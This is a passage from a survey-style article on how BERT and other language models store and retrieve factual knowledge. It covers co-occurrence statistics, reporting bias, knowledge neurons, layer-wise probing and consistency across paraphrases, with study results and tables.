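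OpenAI's larger GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models had the same problem. On a sample of 1,200 pairs, they got around 90 percent right without a distractor, but all fell below chance when one came just before the question. Misra and colleagues did not test people on these sentences, so it is unclear how much a distractor would affect people's answers. They also gave the models no instructions or examples, which may have made the task unnecessarily hard.

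### Newer models

Recent work has mostly moved to generative models. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four instruction-tuned models (2 to 9 billion parameters) questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" The models distinguished members of a class from non-members in 79 to 90 percent of cases. They also usually answered "no" when the question named a different invented property, so they were not just answering "yes" to everything.

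Similarity still influenced the answers. The models were more likely to extend a property from a class to a typical member than to an unusual one, and sometimes extended it to something similar outside the class. The correlation between a "yes" and human-like similarity scores was between 0.59 and 0.68. People also extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. Similarity effects alone are therefore not evidence that a model lacks knowledge of classes. The study used no distracting sentences, so it does not show whether that weakness remains.

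Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, show how a network could learn classes from text that never names them. They invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree, so that entities on the same branch shared properties. They then mixed sentences about these entities into the ordinary training text of generative models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One entity also received an extra property that its nearest neighbour $E$ never had in training. The test was whether the models would extend this property $P$ to $E$ more readily than control properties $C_i$, which belonged to entities in other categories:

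$$\text{advantage} = \log p(P \mid E) - \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i} \log p(C_i \mid E)$$

The advantage was clearly positive, and it vanished when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text. In one model with a billion parameters, grouping the entities' internal vectors by similarity recovered the whole tree. Learning to predict words was enough to produce the classes, so BERT's knowledge of class membership plausibly arose in a similar way, though the study did not include encoders such as BERT.

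Larger models showed a smaller advantage when all of them trained on the same sentences. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large network can memorise each fact separately and so has less need to group the entities. The advantage also faded once training no longer included sentences about the entities.

Property lists from current generative models have different faults from BERT's. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) warns that these models list far more properties than a typical person would know and often invent false ones. It therefore collected properties from people and used language models only to help clean up the answers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two human property-listing studies with leading generative models and found that the models describe abstract concepts with a different mix of sensory, emotional, social and verbal properties than people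 do.

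## How does the training text shape and distort what they know?

BERT and its relatives learned everything described so far from text, so their mistakes must somehow come from it too. Critics who call this knowledge an artefact of the training text can mean three things.

- The model may only repeat words that occur together. If it answers "France" to any question about Paris, it has learned that the two are connected but not how.
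- The model may know only the facts that people write about often.
- The model may inherit distortions in what people write. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, so a model might learn that bananas are green.

A model that repeats word pairs doesn't know the relation between the words, even when its answer is right. A model that knows only common facts may still know those facts well. A model that predicts that bananas are green may have learned its text accurately, in which case the error comes from the text.

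### Which statistics drive BERT's answers?

Counting how often words appear together can't show whether BERT relies on word pairs, because true facts also make words appear together. "Paris" and "France" share many sentences because Paris is in France, so a model that used the full meaning of each sentence would give many of the same answers as one that only counted word pairs. A cleaner experiment would be to edit the training text so that "Paris" appears mostly with another country, train BERT again and check whether its answers change. Doing this for thousands of facts would be too expensive.

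Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated the outcome of such an experiment from the original text and the finished models. They tested three shortcuts:

- repeating the word that filled the gap in an identical training sentence
- giving the answer that occurs most often with the query's wording, such as "was born in", whoever the subject is
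- giving the answer that shares the most sentences with the subject, whatever the wording

They began with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In their graph, facts about the world determine how often a subject and an object occur together. These counts and the available wordings determine the sentences in the training text, the text determines the trained model, and the model and the query determine the prediction. They also used the graph to identify confounders, variables that could make a shortcut look influential when it isn't. For example, BERT might predict France for Paris because France is the country that occurs most often with Paris, or because the pair occurs thousands of times.

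For the shortcut from subject to answer, let $X$ be 1 if an object is the subject's most frequent companion and 0 if it is not. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model predicts that object, and let $C$ be the number of sentences the pair shares, sorted into five ranges. The researchers estimate

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_c P(Y=1 \mid X=x, C=c) \, P(C=c)$$

where $do(X=x)$ means setting $X$ by intervention instead of merely observing it. The formula compares objects only with others in the same range, then averages over the ranges. The effect of the shortcut is the difference between the results for $X=1$ and $X=0$.

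The web browser Safari, for instance, appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. Apple is the name that appears with Safari most often, and Google is a good comparison because its count is similar.

A model with perfect knowledge would also answer "Apple" when asked who makes Safari, so the test needs queries for which a word that often appears with the subject is the wrong answer. Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 sentence patterns that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation. In their examples, the model completes "Safari was sold to ____" with "Boeing", which at least avoids the shortcut of answering "Apple", but it completes "Paris is not the capital of ____" with "France".

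The researchers tested 32 encoders, including 25 versions of BERT-base that differ only in their random starting points and the order of their training text. ALBERT is a more compact relative of BERT. They trained their own RoBERTa on BERT's training text because the original RoBERTa's training text is not public.

| Effect (percentage points) | Identical sentence | Wording and answer | Subject and answer |
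|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 versions of BERT-base (average) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.2 to 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |
| Program that is always right | 1.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Networks with random weights | −0.8 to 0.1 | −3.5 to 3.6 | −0.1 to 0.5 |

BERT-base is 18.5 points more likely to predict an object if it is the one that appears most often with the subject. A program that always used this shortcut would score 100, so word pairs clearly influence BERT's predictions but are far from explaining all of them. Repeating whole sentences matters less, although the researchers counted only exact matches, which excluded even a sentence with an extra comma. In their RoBERTa model, the effect of repeated sentences stayed near zero for about 30 passes through the text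 and then rose slowly. Accuracy on LAMA stayed around 22 percent throughout, so the late memorising evidently added few facts.

The averages combine relations with very different effects. Across the 25 versions of BERT-base, the word that most often appears with the subject has an effect of 58 points for manufacturers and for "capital of", but only 2 points for birthplaces. The wording has an effect of about 50 points for musical genres and for organisation membership.

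BERT's knowledge of capitals held up well when researchers removed cues from names, but much of it now looks like an association between a city and a country that BERT applies whether or not the query is about capitals. Some of the trick queries depend on "not", which BERT often ignores, so the same weakness may explain part of this result. The association between Paris and France is still true information, but it contains less than the triple (Paris, capital-of, France), which also specifies the relation.

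The tiny effect for birthplaces fits the evidence that BERT often guesses them from names. Elazar and colleagues suggest that effects may also be small because the model never retained the facts.

These estimates depend on the causal graph being correct. If the researchers left out a variable that affects both the word counts and the predictions, the estimates are biased, and no test can rule this out. The researchers also can't say for certain why RoBERTa depends more on wording and less on the subject than the other models. But *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing different kinds of clues in a sentence. It finds that pretrained models rely more on words that are close to the gap, or that often occur with the answer, than on the words that determine the answer.

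### How often must a fact appear?

A model may retain a fact only if its training text mentions it many times. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this for generative models by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The largest of the open BLOOM models, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of trivia questions that had around 10 such documents and over 55 percent of those that had around 10,000.

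The counts are rough, since only 33 percent of the 300 counted documents that the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question. People who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues tested directly, on a small scale, the effect that Elazar and colleagues could only estimate. They deleted all the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 percent of the training text, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters from scratch. The retrained model did much worse than the original on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On rare facts the two models differed little, because the original had also rarely answered questions about them correctly.

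The experiment shows that the documents cause the knowledge, but not whether the model learned from the statement "Dante was born in Florence" or from the two names appearing together. Kang and Choi (2023) examined this in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, using LAMA's Wikidata queries and the Pile, the public training text of the generative model GPT-J. Their program ignored the relation and picked the candidate that shared the most documents with the subject. Given the list of possible answers for each relation, it got about 60 percent right, as many as GPT-J. The fastText comparison exposed the same weakness in LAMA.

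GPT-J's mistakes provide better evidence, because there the counts and the truth disagree.

| Query | Right answer (shared documents) | GPT-J's answer (shared documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs is owned by ____ | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| La Promesse was created in ____ | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Tim Mitchell was born in ____ | Detroit (19) | London (246) |

In 38 percent of its errors, GPT-J chose a word that appears with the subject in more documents than the right answer does. The share rises to 95 percent for facts whose subject and answer almost never appear together. Some of that rise is expected, because when the right answer's count is close to zero, nearly any wrong answer will have a higher one. In the other 62 percent of errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject no more often than the right one, so a preference for frequent pairs can't explain those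 errors.

Kang and Choi tried to reduce the problem by fine-tuning GPT-J on LAMA facts, after removing those with the most lopsided counts. This helped the model memorise rare facts in the training set but made almost no difference to rare facts it had not trained on.

Several recent studies have searched the full training text of open models and found that models recall facts better when those facts appear more often. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that frequency strongly predicts recall across languages, and that models learn many common facts early in training. In *NanoKnow* (2026), accuracy is more than twice as high for answers supported by more than 50 documents as for answers supported by 1 to 5. *LMEnt* (2025) finds that the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer predicts recall better than the subject's popularity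 on Wikipedia. As training goes on, however, models both learn and forget frequent facts more often than rare ones.

Raw counts can also mislead. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) describes pairs that rarely occur together but that models recall well, because the object appears almost every time the subject does. A better guide is the share of the subject's passages that also mention the object,

$$P(o \mid s) = \frac{N_{s,o}}{N_s}$$

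where $N_s$ counts passages with the subject and $N_{s,o}$ counts passages with both. An obscure composer who appears in 10 passages, all of which mention Florence, has a share of 100 percent. A celebrity with 100,000 passages, 1,000 of which mention Florence, has a share of 1 percent, despite a count that is a hundred times higher.

Frequent exposure may also produce something more structured than a set of word pairs. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) searched generative models for linear formulas that each turn the subject's vector into the object's across a whole relation. Such a formula usually exists when the relation's subjects and objects occur together often enough on average, even early in training. It is closer to a knowledge graph's labelled link than a bare association is, although the study covers generative models, not encoders.

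Researchers have disagreed about whether larger models solve the problem of rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend line and estimated that good accuracy on rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) found that size mainly improves memory for popular facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which tested 38 models on scholarly references, finds that larger models do extend their recall to more obscure topics. It fits recall with an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

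$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log N + c \log f)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $f$ measures how much training text covers the topic, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The curve could account for both results. A very obscure fact sits on its flat lower end, where a moderately larger model gains almost nothing, and a much larger model reaches the steep part. The fit explains about 60 percent of the variation among the 16 models used to build it, so other things matter too. Gemma-2B's better score on BEAR than the larger OPT-6.7B suggests that training methods are among them, and Kandpal and colleagues' estimate assumed that these would stay the same.

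A model can also fail on a fact that is in its training text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on a new generative model, describes retrieving web pages that answer benchmark questions and checking whether the training text already included them. This separates facts the model never had a chance to learn from facts it failed to learn. The T-REx facts in LAMA that BERT gets wrong mostly belong in the second group, because they come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text.

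Relying on frequent pairs is sometimes reasonable. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports an audit of 700 sentences, in which 81 percent of sentences were correct when their names occurred together at least 20 times in a large body of text, compared with 24 percent when the names never occurred together. People who lack better information also trust claims they have encountered often. But relying on frequency fails for the rare facts and surprising exceptions that users are most likely to look up.

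### What people leave unwritten

Frequency in text is a good guide to truth only if people write about things in proportion to how often they occur. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) showed that this assumption can fail badly. They called the mismatch reporting bias and illustrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text.

| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
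|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,844,000 | breathed | 725,000 |
| was late | 369,000 | was on time | 24,000 |
| won the race | 66,000 | lost the race | 10,000 |
| his, her, my or your eyes | 18,455,000 | his, her, my or your spleen | 47,000 |

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why text misrepresents how common things are. First, the philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to provide as much information as the listener needs and no more, so people rarely mention that a man has two legs or that a pencil is yellow. Second, people write about what interests them. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million, yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

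Hand-built databases have the same bias. Cyc, a large commonsense database written by experts, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it had entries for from that period were famous.

Text often implies the information it leaves unstated. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A program that only collects explicit statements misses such evidence. A network that learns to predict words from the surrounding text might pick it up, so it was an open question whether BERT would do better than the raw counts.

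### Do the models copy the bias or correct it?

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to repeat Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons. They compared published statistics on how often actions really occur, such as how many times a person breathes or blinks in a lifetime, with the models' scores for words in sentences such as "The person is ____". They measured the mismatch between the two distributions by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Plain web counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 each scored 3.77.

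All three models were therefore further from reality than the counts. They did better on some everyday actions, including eating and blinking, but overestimated how often rare ones happen. BERT's top completion for "The person is ____" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suspect that BERT overestimates dying because Wikipedia contains many biographies of dead people, while RoBERTa, which was trained on more web text, overestimates newsworthy events such as murders and arrests.

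The test is somewhat unfair to the models. A sentence that begins "The person is" is more likely to end in "killed" than in "breathing", and a model trained to predict text should reflect that. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores are not meant as frequencies, though people often use them to judge plausibility.

Their test of colours had a different problem, because the right answers came from Wikipedia sentences, which occasionally describe unusual things such as a blue cat. A model could therefore score well by reproducing the bias in the text. BERT-large filled in the hidden colour correctly in 56 percent of the sentences, and in 70 percent after further training on sentences of the same kind.

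Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, instead asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and used these ratings as the right answers. They then sorted the objects into those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that come in any colour, such as shirts.

Writers mention colours mostly when readers can't guess them. In Google's collection of digitised books, a colour word comes directly before the name in about 6 percent of mentions of single-colour objects, compared with 20 percent for objects that can be any colour. "Green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Choosing the colour that appears most often with each single-colour object in these books gives the right answer only 44 percent of the time. The best RoBERTa model scored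 43 percent and the best GPT-2 model 40 percent, even though Paik and colleagues tested each object with several sentence patterns and kept the best result.

The models' colour rankings also correlated more closely with the book counts (about 0.63 on average for single-colour objects) than with people's judgments (about 0.40). Paik and colleagues conclude that reporting bias limits what a model can learn from text, but two results weaken this conclusion. The correlations are almost the same for objects that can be any colour, even though writers omit the colour of these objects much less often. The models on average amplified the bias for objects with one or a few typical colours, but RoBERTa's rankings were slightly closer to people's than the book counts were, so it had corrected a little of the bias.

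Larger models corrected for reporting bias far more. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, both generative models trained only on text. The table covers objects with one typical colour. The GPT-3 and PaLM models received five examples first, and the GPT-3 sizes are estimates.

| Source of the answer | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with people | Correlation with book counts |
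|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book counts | – | 43.9 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| RoBERTa-large | 335 million | 42.9 | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 19.7 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 53.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 82.3 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 80.8 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

RoBERTa-large ranked "green" first for bananas. The largest models agree more with people than with the books, so they are not just reproducing the most frequent phrases. They may have drawn on longer passages that state or imply the usual colour, which counts of neighbouring words miss. Whatever they drew on, the information was available in text, and RoBERTa's failure is better evidence of the limits of small models than of the limits of learning from text. However, the comparison includes no BERT-style encoder as large as these models.

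Scale does not make up for everything that training text leaves out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images with captions. People captioning a photo rarely mention which object is to the left of another, how many objects there are, or what is absent. The researchers estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of web images, describe a spatial relation. Open models scored on average 54 points lower than people on questions about space, number, time and negation, and more data or larger models did not fix this. Training on captions written to include the missing information did help.

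Colour probably differs from these skills in how much one example helps with the next. Kamath and colleagues point out that black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Negation is also rare in captions, and a similar shortage in ordinary text may explain BERT's trouble with "not". But in Kassner and Schütze's artificial language, plenty of negative sentences were not enough on their own to teach negation.

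### Can text alone give genuine knowledge?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text learns form without meaning. Form is the words, and meaning is their link to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people sending messages. It can predict which replies usually follow which messages, but it has never encountered the things on land that the messages describe, so it can't help when an islander faces a new danger. Paik and colleagues, whose title refers to this octopus, interpret their colour results as support for the argument.

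Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill took the opposite view in 2022, arguing that much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. On their account, a model can capture important aspects of meaning from text if its internal states relate to one another in the right way, and researchers have to examine those states to tell whether they do.

Human knowledge gives this view some support, because people also learn a great deal from words, including everything they know about Dante's birth. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals were consistent with the inadequate information in sighted people's speech. Weir and colleagues describe what people know about everyday concepts as "stereotypic tacit assumptions", which speakers need to understand one another. If stereotypes count as knowledge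 in people, BERT's can't be ruled out as knowledge just because they are stereotypes.

Test scores can't settle the part of this dispute that is about definitions. If meaning requires contact with the world, an octopus that correctly names the colour of every fruit still hasn't learned what the words mean. But the two positions also suggest different expectations about what models trained on text can do.

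If text lacks the necessary information, text-only models should lag on facts that people learn by looking, however large the models become, and adding images should close the gap. If relations among words carry most of the content, the gap should shrink as models learn more of those relations. The colour results from GPT-3 and PaLM favour the second expectation. Paik and colleagues did find that CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, represented colours better than the small text-only models. After a probe had trained on 311 objects, CLIP's correlation with people's judgments was 0.64, against 0.55 for RoBERTa. But that comparison came before the larger models, and CLIP's training differs from that of the text-only models in more ways than the use of images. Kamath and colleagues' results also show that images alone are not sufficient.

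A stricter test would examine how a model relates colours to each other. Liu and colleagues note that a model can match objects with colour names without knowing, for example, that scarlet is a kind of red. If a text-only model's internal vectors arranged colours as people perceive them, that would be good evidence for Piantadosi and Hill's account, because a model that had only memorised a list of objects and colours would have no such arrangement.

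Another test is whether a model can use a fact for anything besides answering a direct question. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes learning co-occurrences from learning factual associations by whether the knowledge carries over to reasoning. BERT does badly by this standard. It answers "France" to both "Paris is the capital of ____" and "Paris is not the capital of ____", so it has not learned the role of "capital", which includes what the concept rules out. On this example, BERT falls short even on the view that is more generous to text.

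## Is the knowledge one store that gives consistent answers?

A well-designed database stores each fact in one place. Every query about Dante's birthplace reaches the same record, so the answers agree, and correcting the record corrects every answer. Researchers have tested whether BERT and related models work this way, and more recently whether much larger generative models do. They have looked inside the models for the place that holds a fact, and have asked for the same fact in several ways and compared the answers.

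### Feed-forward layers as memories

Each layer of a Transformer has two main parts. The attention part mixes information between the words of a passage. The feed-forward part then processes each word's vector separately, and it contains about two thirds of the layer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that it works like a lookup table. Apart from some constants, it turns an input vector $\mathbf{x}$ into

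$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i) \, \mathbf{v}_i$$

The learned vectors $\mathbf{k}_i$ are the keys and the $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the values. The product $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i$ measures how well the input matches a key, and $f$ sets negative products to zero. The better a key matches, the more of its value goes into the output. Unlike a database lookup that returns one record, this sum blends the values of all matching keys.

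Geva and colleagues examined a generative model with 16 layers and 4,096 key-value pairs in each. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each key, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the matching texts often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they tended to share a topic, such as television shows, or a meaning, such as one thing being part of another.

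The values in the upper layers also favoured words that follow the pattern. In up to 3.5 percent of pairs, the value's top word was the word that followed the best-matching text, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance.

However, a single key-value pair rarely decides a prediction. A typical input activates hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value in the layer. Geva and colleagues expected BERT to behave similarly but did not test it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still treats knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of these layers.

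### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 key-value pairs each. They call the strength of a match, $w_i = f(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i)$, the activation of a neuron. To measure how much a neuron contributes to a right answer, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}_i$ and added up the effect on the answer's probability $P$:

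$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i} \, d\alpha$$

A neuron with a high score for "The capital of Ireland is ____" might help with the sentence's grammar rather than supply the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore scored neurons on an average of about nine wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. They adjusted the cut-off until each relation's facts had between two and five neurons on average. The overall average of 4.1 neurons per fact is partly a result of this adjustment, so it doesn't show that four neurons are enough to hold a fact.

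These knowledge neurons affect BERT's answers. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. When Dai and colleagues instead picked neurons for being highly active, the same changes moved the probability by less than 2 percent. Two facts shared 1.2 knowledge neurons on average if they had the same relation, and almost none if they had different relations. Most of the knowledge neurons were in the top layers.

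Some of these neurons seem to respond to a relation, not just to a pair of names. Among web sentences that mention both Ireland and Dublin, the neurons for Ireland's capital were most active for those that describe Dublin as the capital and least active for those that describe it as a good place to visit. This suggests that BERT has something more specific than the loose association between city and country that explains many of its answers about capitals. However, Dai and colleagues give such examples for only three facts.

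They also tried to edit facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the values that belong to a fact's neurons and adding eight times the new answer's vector. BERT then gave the new answer in 34 percent of cases, some other answer in 14 percent, and the old one in the rest. The same edit to a database record would work every time. Deleting a record also removes the fact completely, while switching off BERT's knowledge neurons leaves most of the right answer's probability in place.

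### Do the neurons hold knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same method to look for grammar. They searched BERT-base for neurons that help it choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. They found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural, both in the upper layers, where the factual neurons are.

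Switching off the plural neuron made "these", "both" and "several" less probable. It did the same to "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns although grammar doesn't require it to. The neuron therefore seems to respond to which words appear together. Switching off the neurons flipped at most 5.2 percent of BERT's choices between a singular and a plural form.

Finding grammar neurons shows that the method finds neurons for regular predictions of any kind, so finding a few influential ones is weak evidence of a separate store of facts. It doesn't prove that the other neurons hold no facts, because BERT must represent grammar somewhere.

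Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a later editing method that changes feed-forward weights, on generative models. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". That test is a little harsh, since the edit did not specify that Rome was no longer Italy's capital. It is harder to excuse that, after they edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Weak edits can't explain these failures, because ROME changed over 96 percent of the answers it targeted in the tests on GPT-2 XL. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, which they do not consider knowledge.

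### Answers that appear and disappear between layers

LAMA tests only BERT's final output. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) tested all 12 layers of BERT-base. They gave each layer its own output layer, trained these output layers to fill gaps in Wikipedia text while leaving BERT unchanged, and ran the LAMA queries on every layer. Accuracy rose steeply after the eighth layer, which fits the position of the knowledge neurons.

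Some right answers appeared in an earlier layer but were lost by the last one. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ____", the tenth layer ranked Philadelphia first and the last layer ranked it 26th. The last layer missed 18 percent of the T-REx facts that at least one layer got right, and about a third of those in the other parts of LAMA. These figures probably overstate the loss, because any of the 12 layers could have got a fact right by chance.

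Fine-tuning can worsen the loss of facts between a model's middle and last layers. In the original BERT, 7 percent of the T-REx relations were recalled better from a middle layer than from the last one. After fine-tuning on the SQuAD reading test, 43 percent were. So some facts that seem to be missing from a fine-tuned encoder may still be stored in its earlier layers but no longer reach the output.

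In an extended version of the study, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) trained BERT on LAMA's own facts, with the answers hidden. They trained one copy on short sentences worded like the test, such as "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm," and the other on the passages that the facts came from. They then ran the usual test on both copies.

| LAMA queries correct (%) | Google-RE | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 10 | 29 |
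| After ten passes over short sentences | 96 | 87 |
| After ten passes over full passages | 17 | 36 |

BERT could store nearly all of these facts, but training it on a fact in one form did little to improve its answers about that fact in another form. Wording may not be the only reason. The passages also contain other facts that compete for BERT's capacity, and BERT could sometimes have worked out the hidden word from the rest of the passage without retaining it. Still, an editor can add a birthplace to a knowledge graph without anticipating how later questions will be worded.

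### One fact in several wordings

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of paraphrases with 328 sentence patterns. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer per subject. For a relation with $n$ wordings, an encoder's consistency is the share of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of wordings for which it gives the same answer, right or wrong. They limited the encoders to a list of possible answers for each relation, which makes agreement easier.

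| Average over relations (%) | Same answer to both wordings | Right under LAMA's wording | Right under at least one wording | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.5 | 45.8 | 63.0 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 61.1 | 48.1 | 65.7 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.3 | 43.2 | 60.1 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 52.1 | 41.7 | 58.8 | 23.8 |
| Most common answer | 100 | 23.1 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

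BERT-large gave different answers to almost four in ten pairs of equivalent queries. On the strictest measure, in the last column, it scored only about six points higher than a program that always gives the most common answer. BERT did better than RoBERTa and ALBERT, perhaps because Wikipedia makes up a much larger share of its training text.

BERT-large correctly answered that the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw was born in Amsterdam when the query said "was born in", but it answered "Madagascar" for "is native to" and "Luxembourg" for "is a ____-born person". It named Microsoft, Google or Sony as the maker of iCloud, depending on the wording. For Yahoo! Messenger, its answer was consistent but wrong, naming Microsoft as the maker every time.

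Consistency varied by relation, from 92 percent for "capital of" to 44 percent for "owned by". It was higher for facts that BERT-large got right at least once (65 percent) than for facts it never got right (48 percent). Guessing therefore explains some of the inconsistency, but BERT-large often gave conflicting answers even about facts it could retrieve.

Elazar and colleagues had graduate students check a sample of the pairs, and the students accepted 95.5 percent as paraphrases. Some wordings may differ slightly in meaning, since a person can be native to a region as well as to a city, for example. But BERT-large was only 79 percent consistent even when two patterns used the same key words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order.

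BERT-large's internal vectors also reflect the wording of a query. For queries about capitals, the vectors for the missing word mostly grouped by sentence pattern, not by country. This grouping is weak evidence about how consistent the answers are, because capitals are among BERT's most consistent relations and, across relations, the grouping had almost no correlation with consistency.

Elazar and colleagues managed to make BERT-base somewhat more consistent with further training. If $Q_n$ and $Q_m$ are the probabilities it gives to the possible answers under two wordings, the training penalised the difference between them, measured by KL divergence in both directions:

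$$D_{KL}(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n)$$

The model was trained on three relations, with a penalty for inconsistent answers, and tested on 25 others. Its consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 percent, and the share of facts it got right under every wording rose from 27.3 to 33.2 percent. The same training without the penalty raised these figures to 60.9 and 30.9 percent, so the penalty accounts for about half of the first gain and about 40 percent of the second.

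*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translated ParaRel into 45 languages and found that two multilingual encoders are about as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less consistent in the other languages.

### From singular to plural

A graph that contains (robin, IsA, bird) needs no second entry for the plural "robins". "Bird" is a hypernym of "robin" because it names a broader class that includes robins. Encoders do relatively well on such facts. Hanna and Mareček found in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* that BERT named the right hypernym in up to 57 percent of cases when the test included only hypernyms it could in principle produce.

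*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT could complete plural versions of singular sentences it got right, such as "A robin is a ____". It could not do so reliably, so its success with the singular sentences was poor evidence that it had a general record of what robins are.

The article before the gap may explain part of the difference. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) points out that "a" or "an" is a clue to the next word. After "a hammer is a", BERT-large's top predictions include "tool", "weapon" and "device", while after "a hammer is an", they include "object", "instrument" and "implement". Ravichander and colleagues always used the article that fits the right answer. Plural sentences have no article there, so BERT doesn't get this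 clue.

### Does a larger model store each fact once?

Paraphrase studies change the words of a query but keep its format. Generative models can also answer open questions, pick from a list or judge whether a statement is true. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) used these formats to test whether a model has a single store of facts, but did not test encoders.

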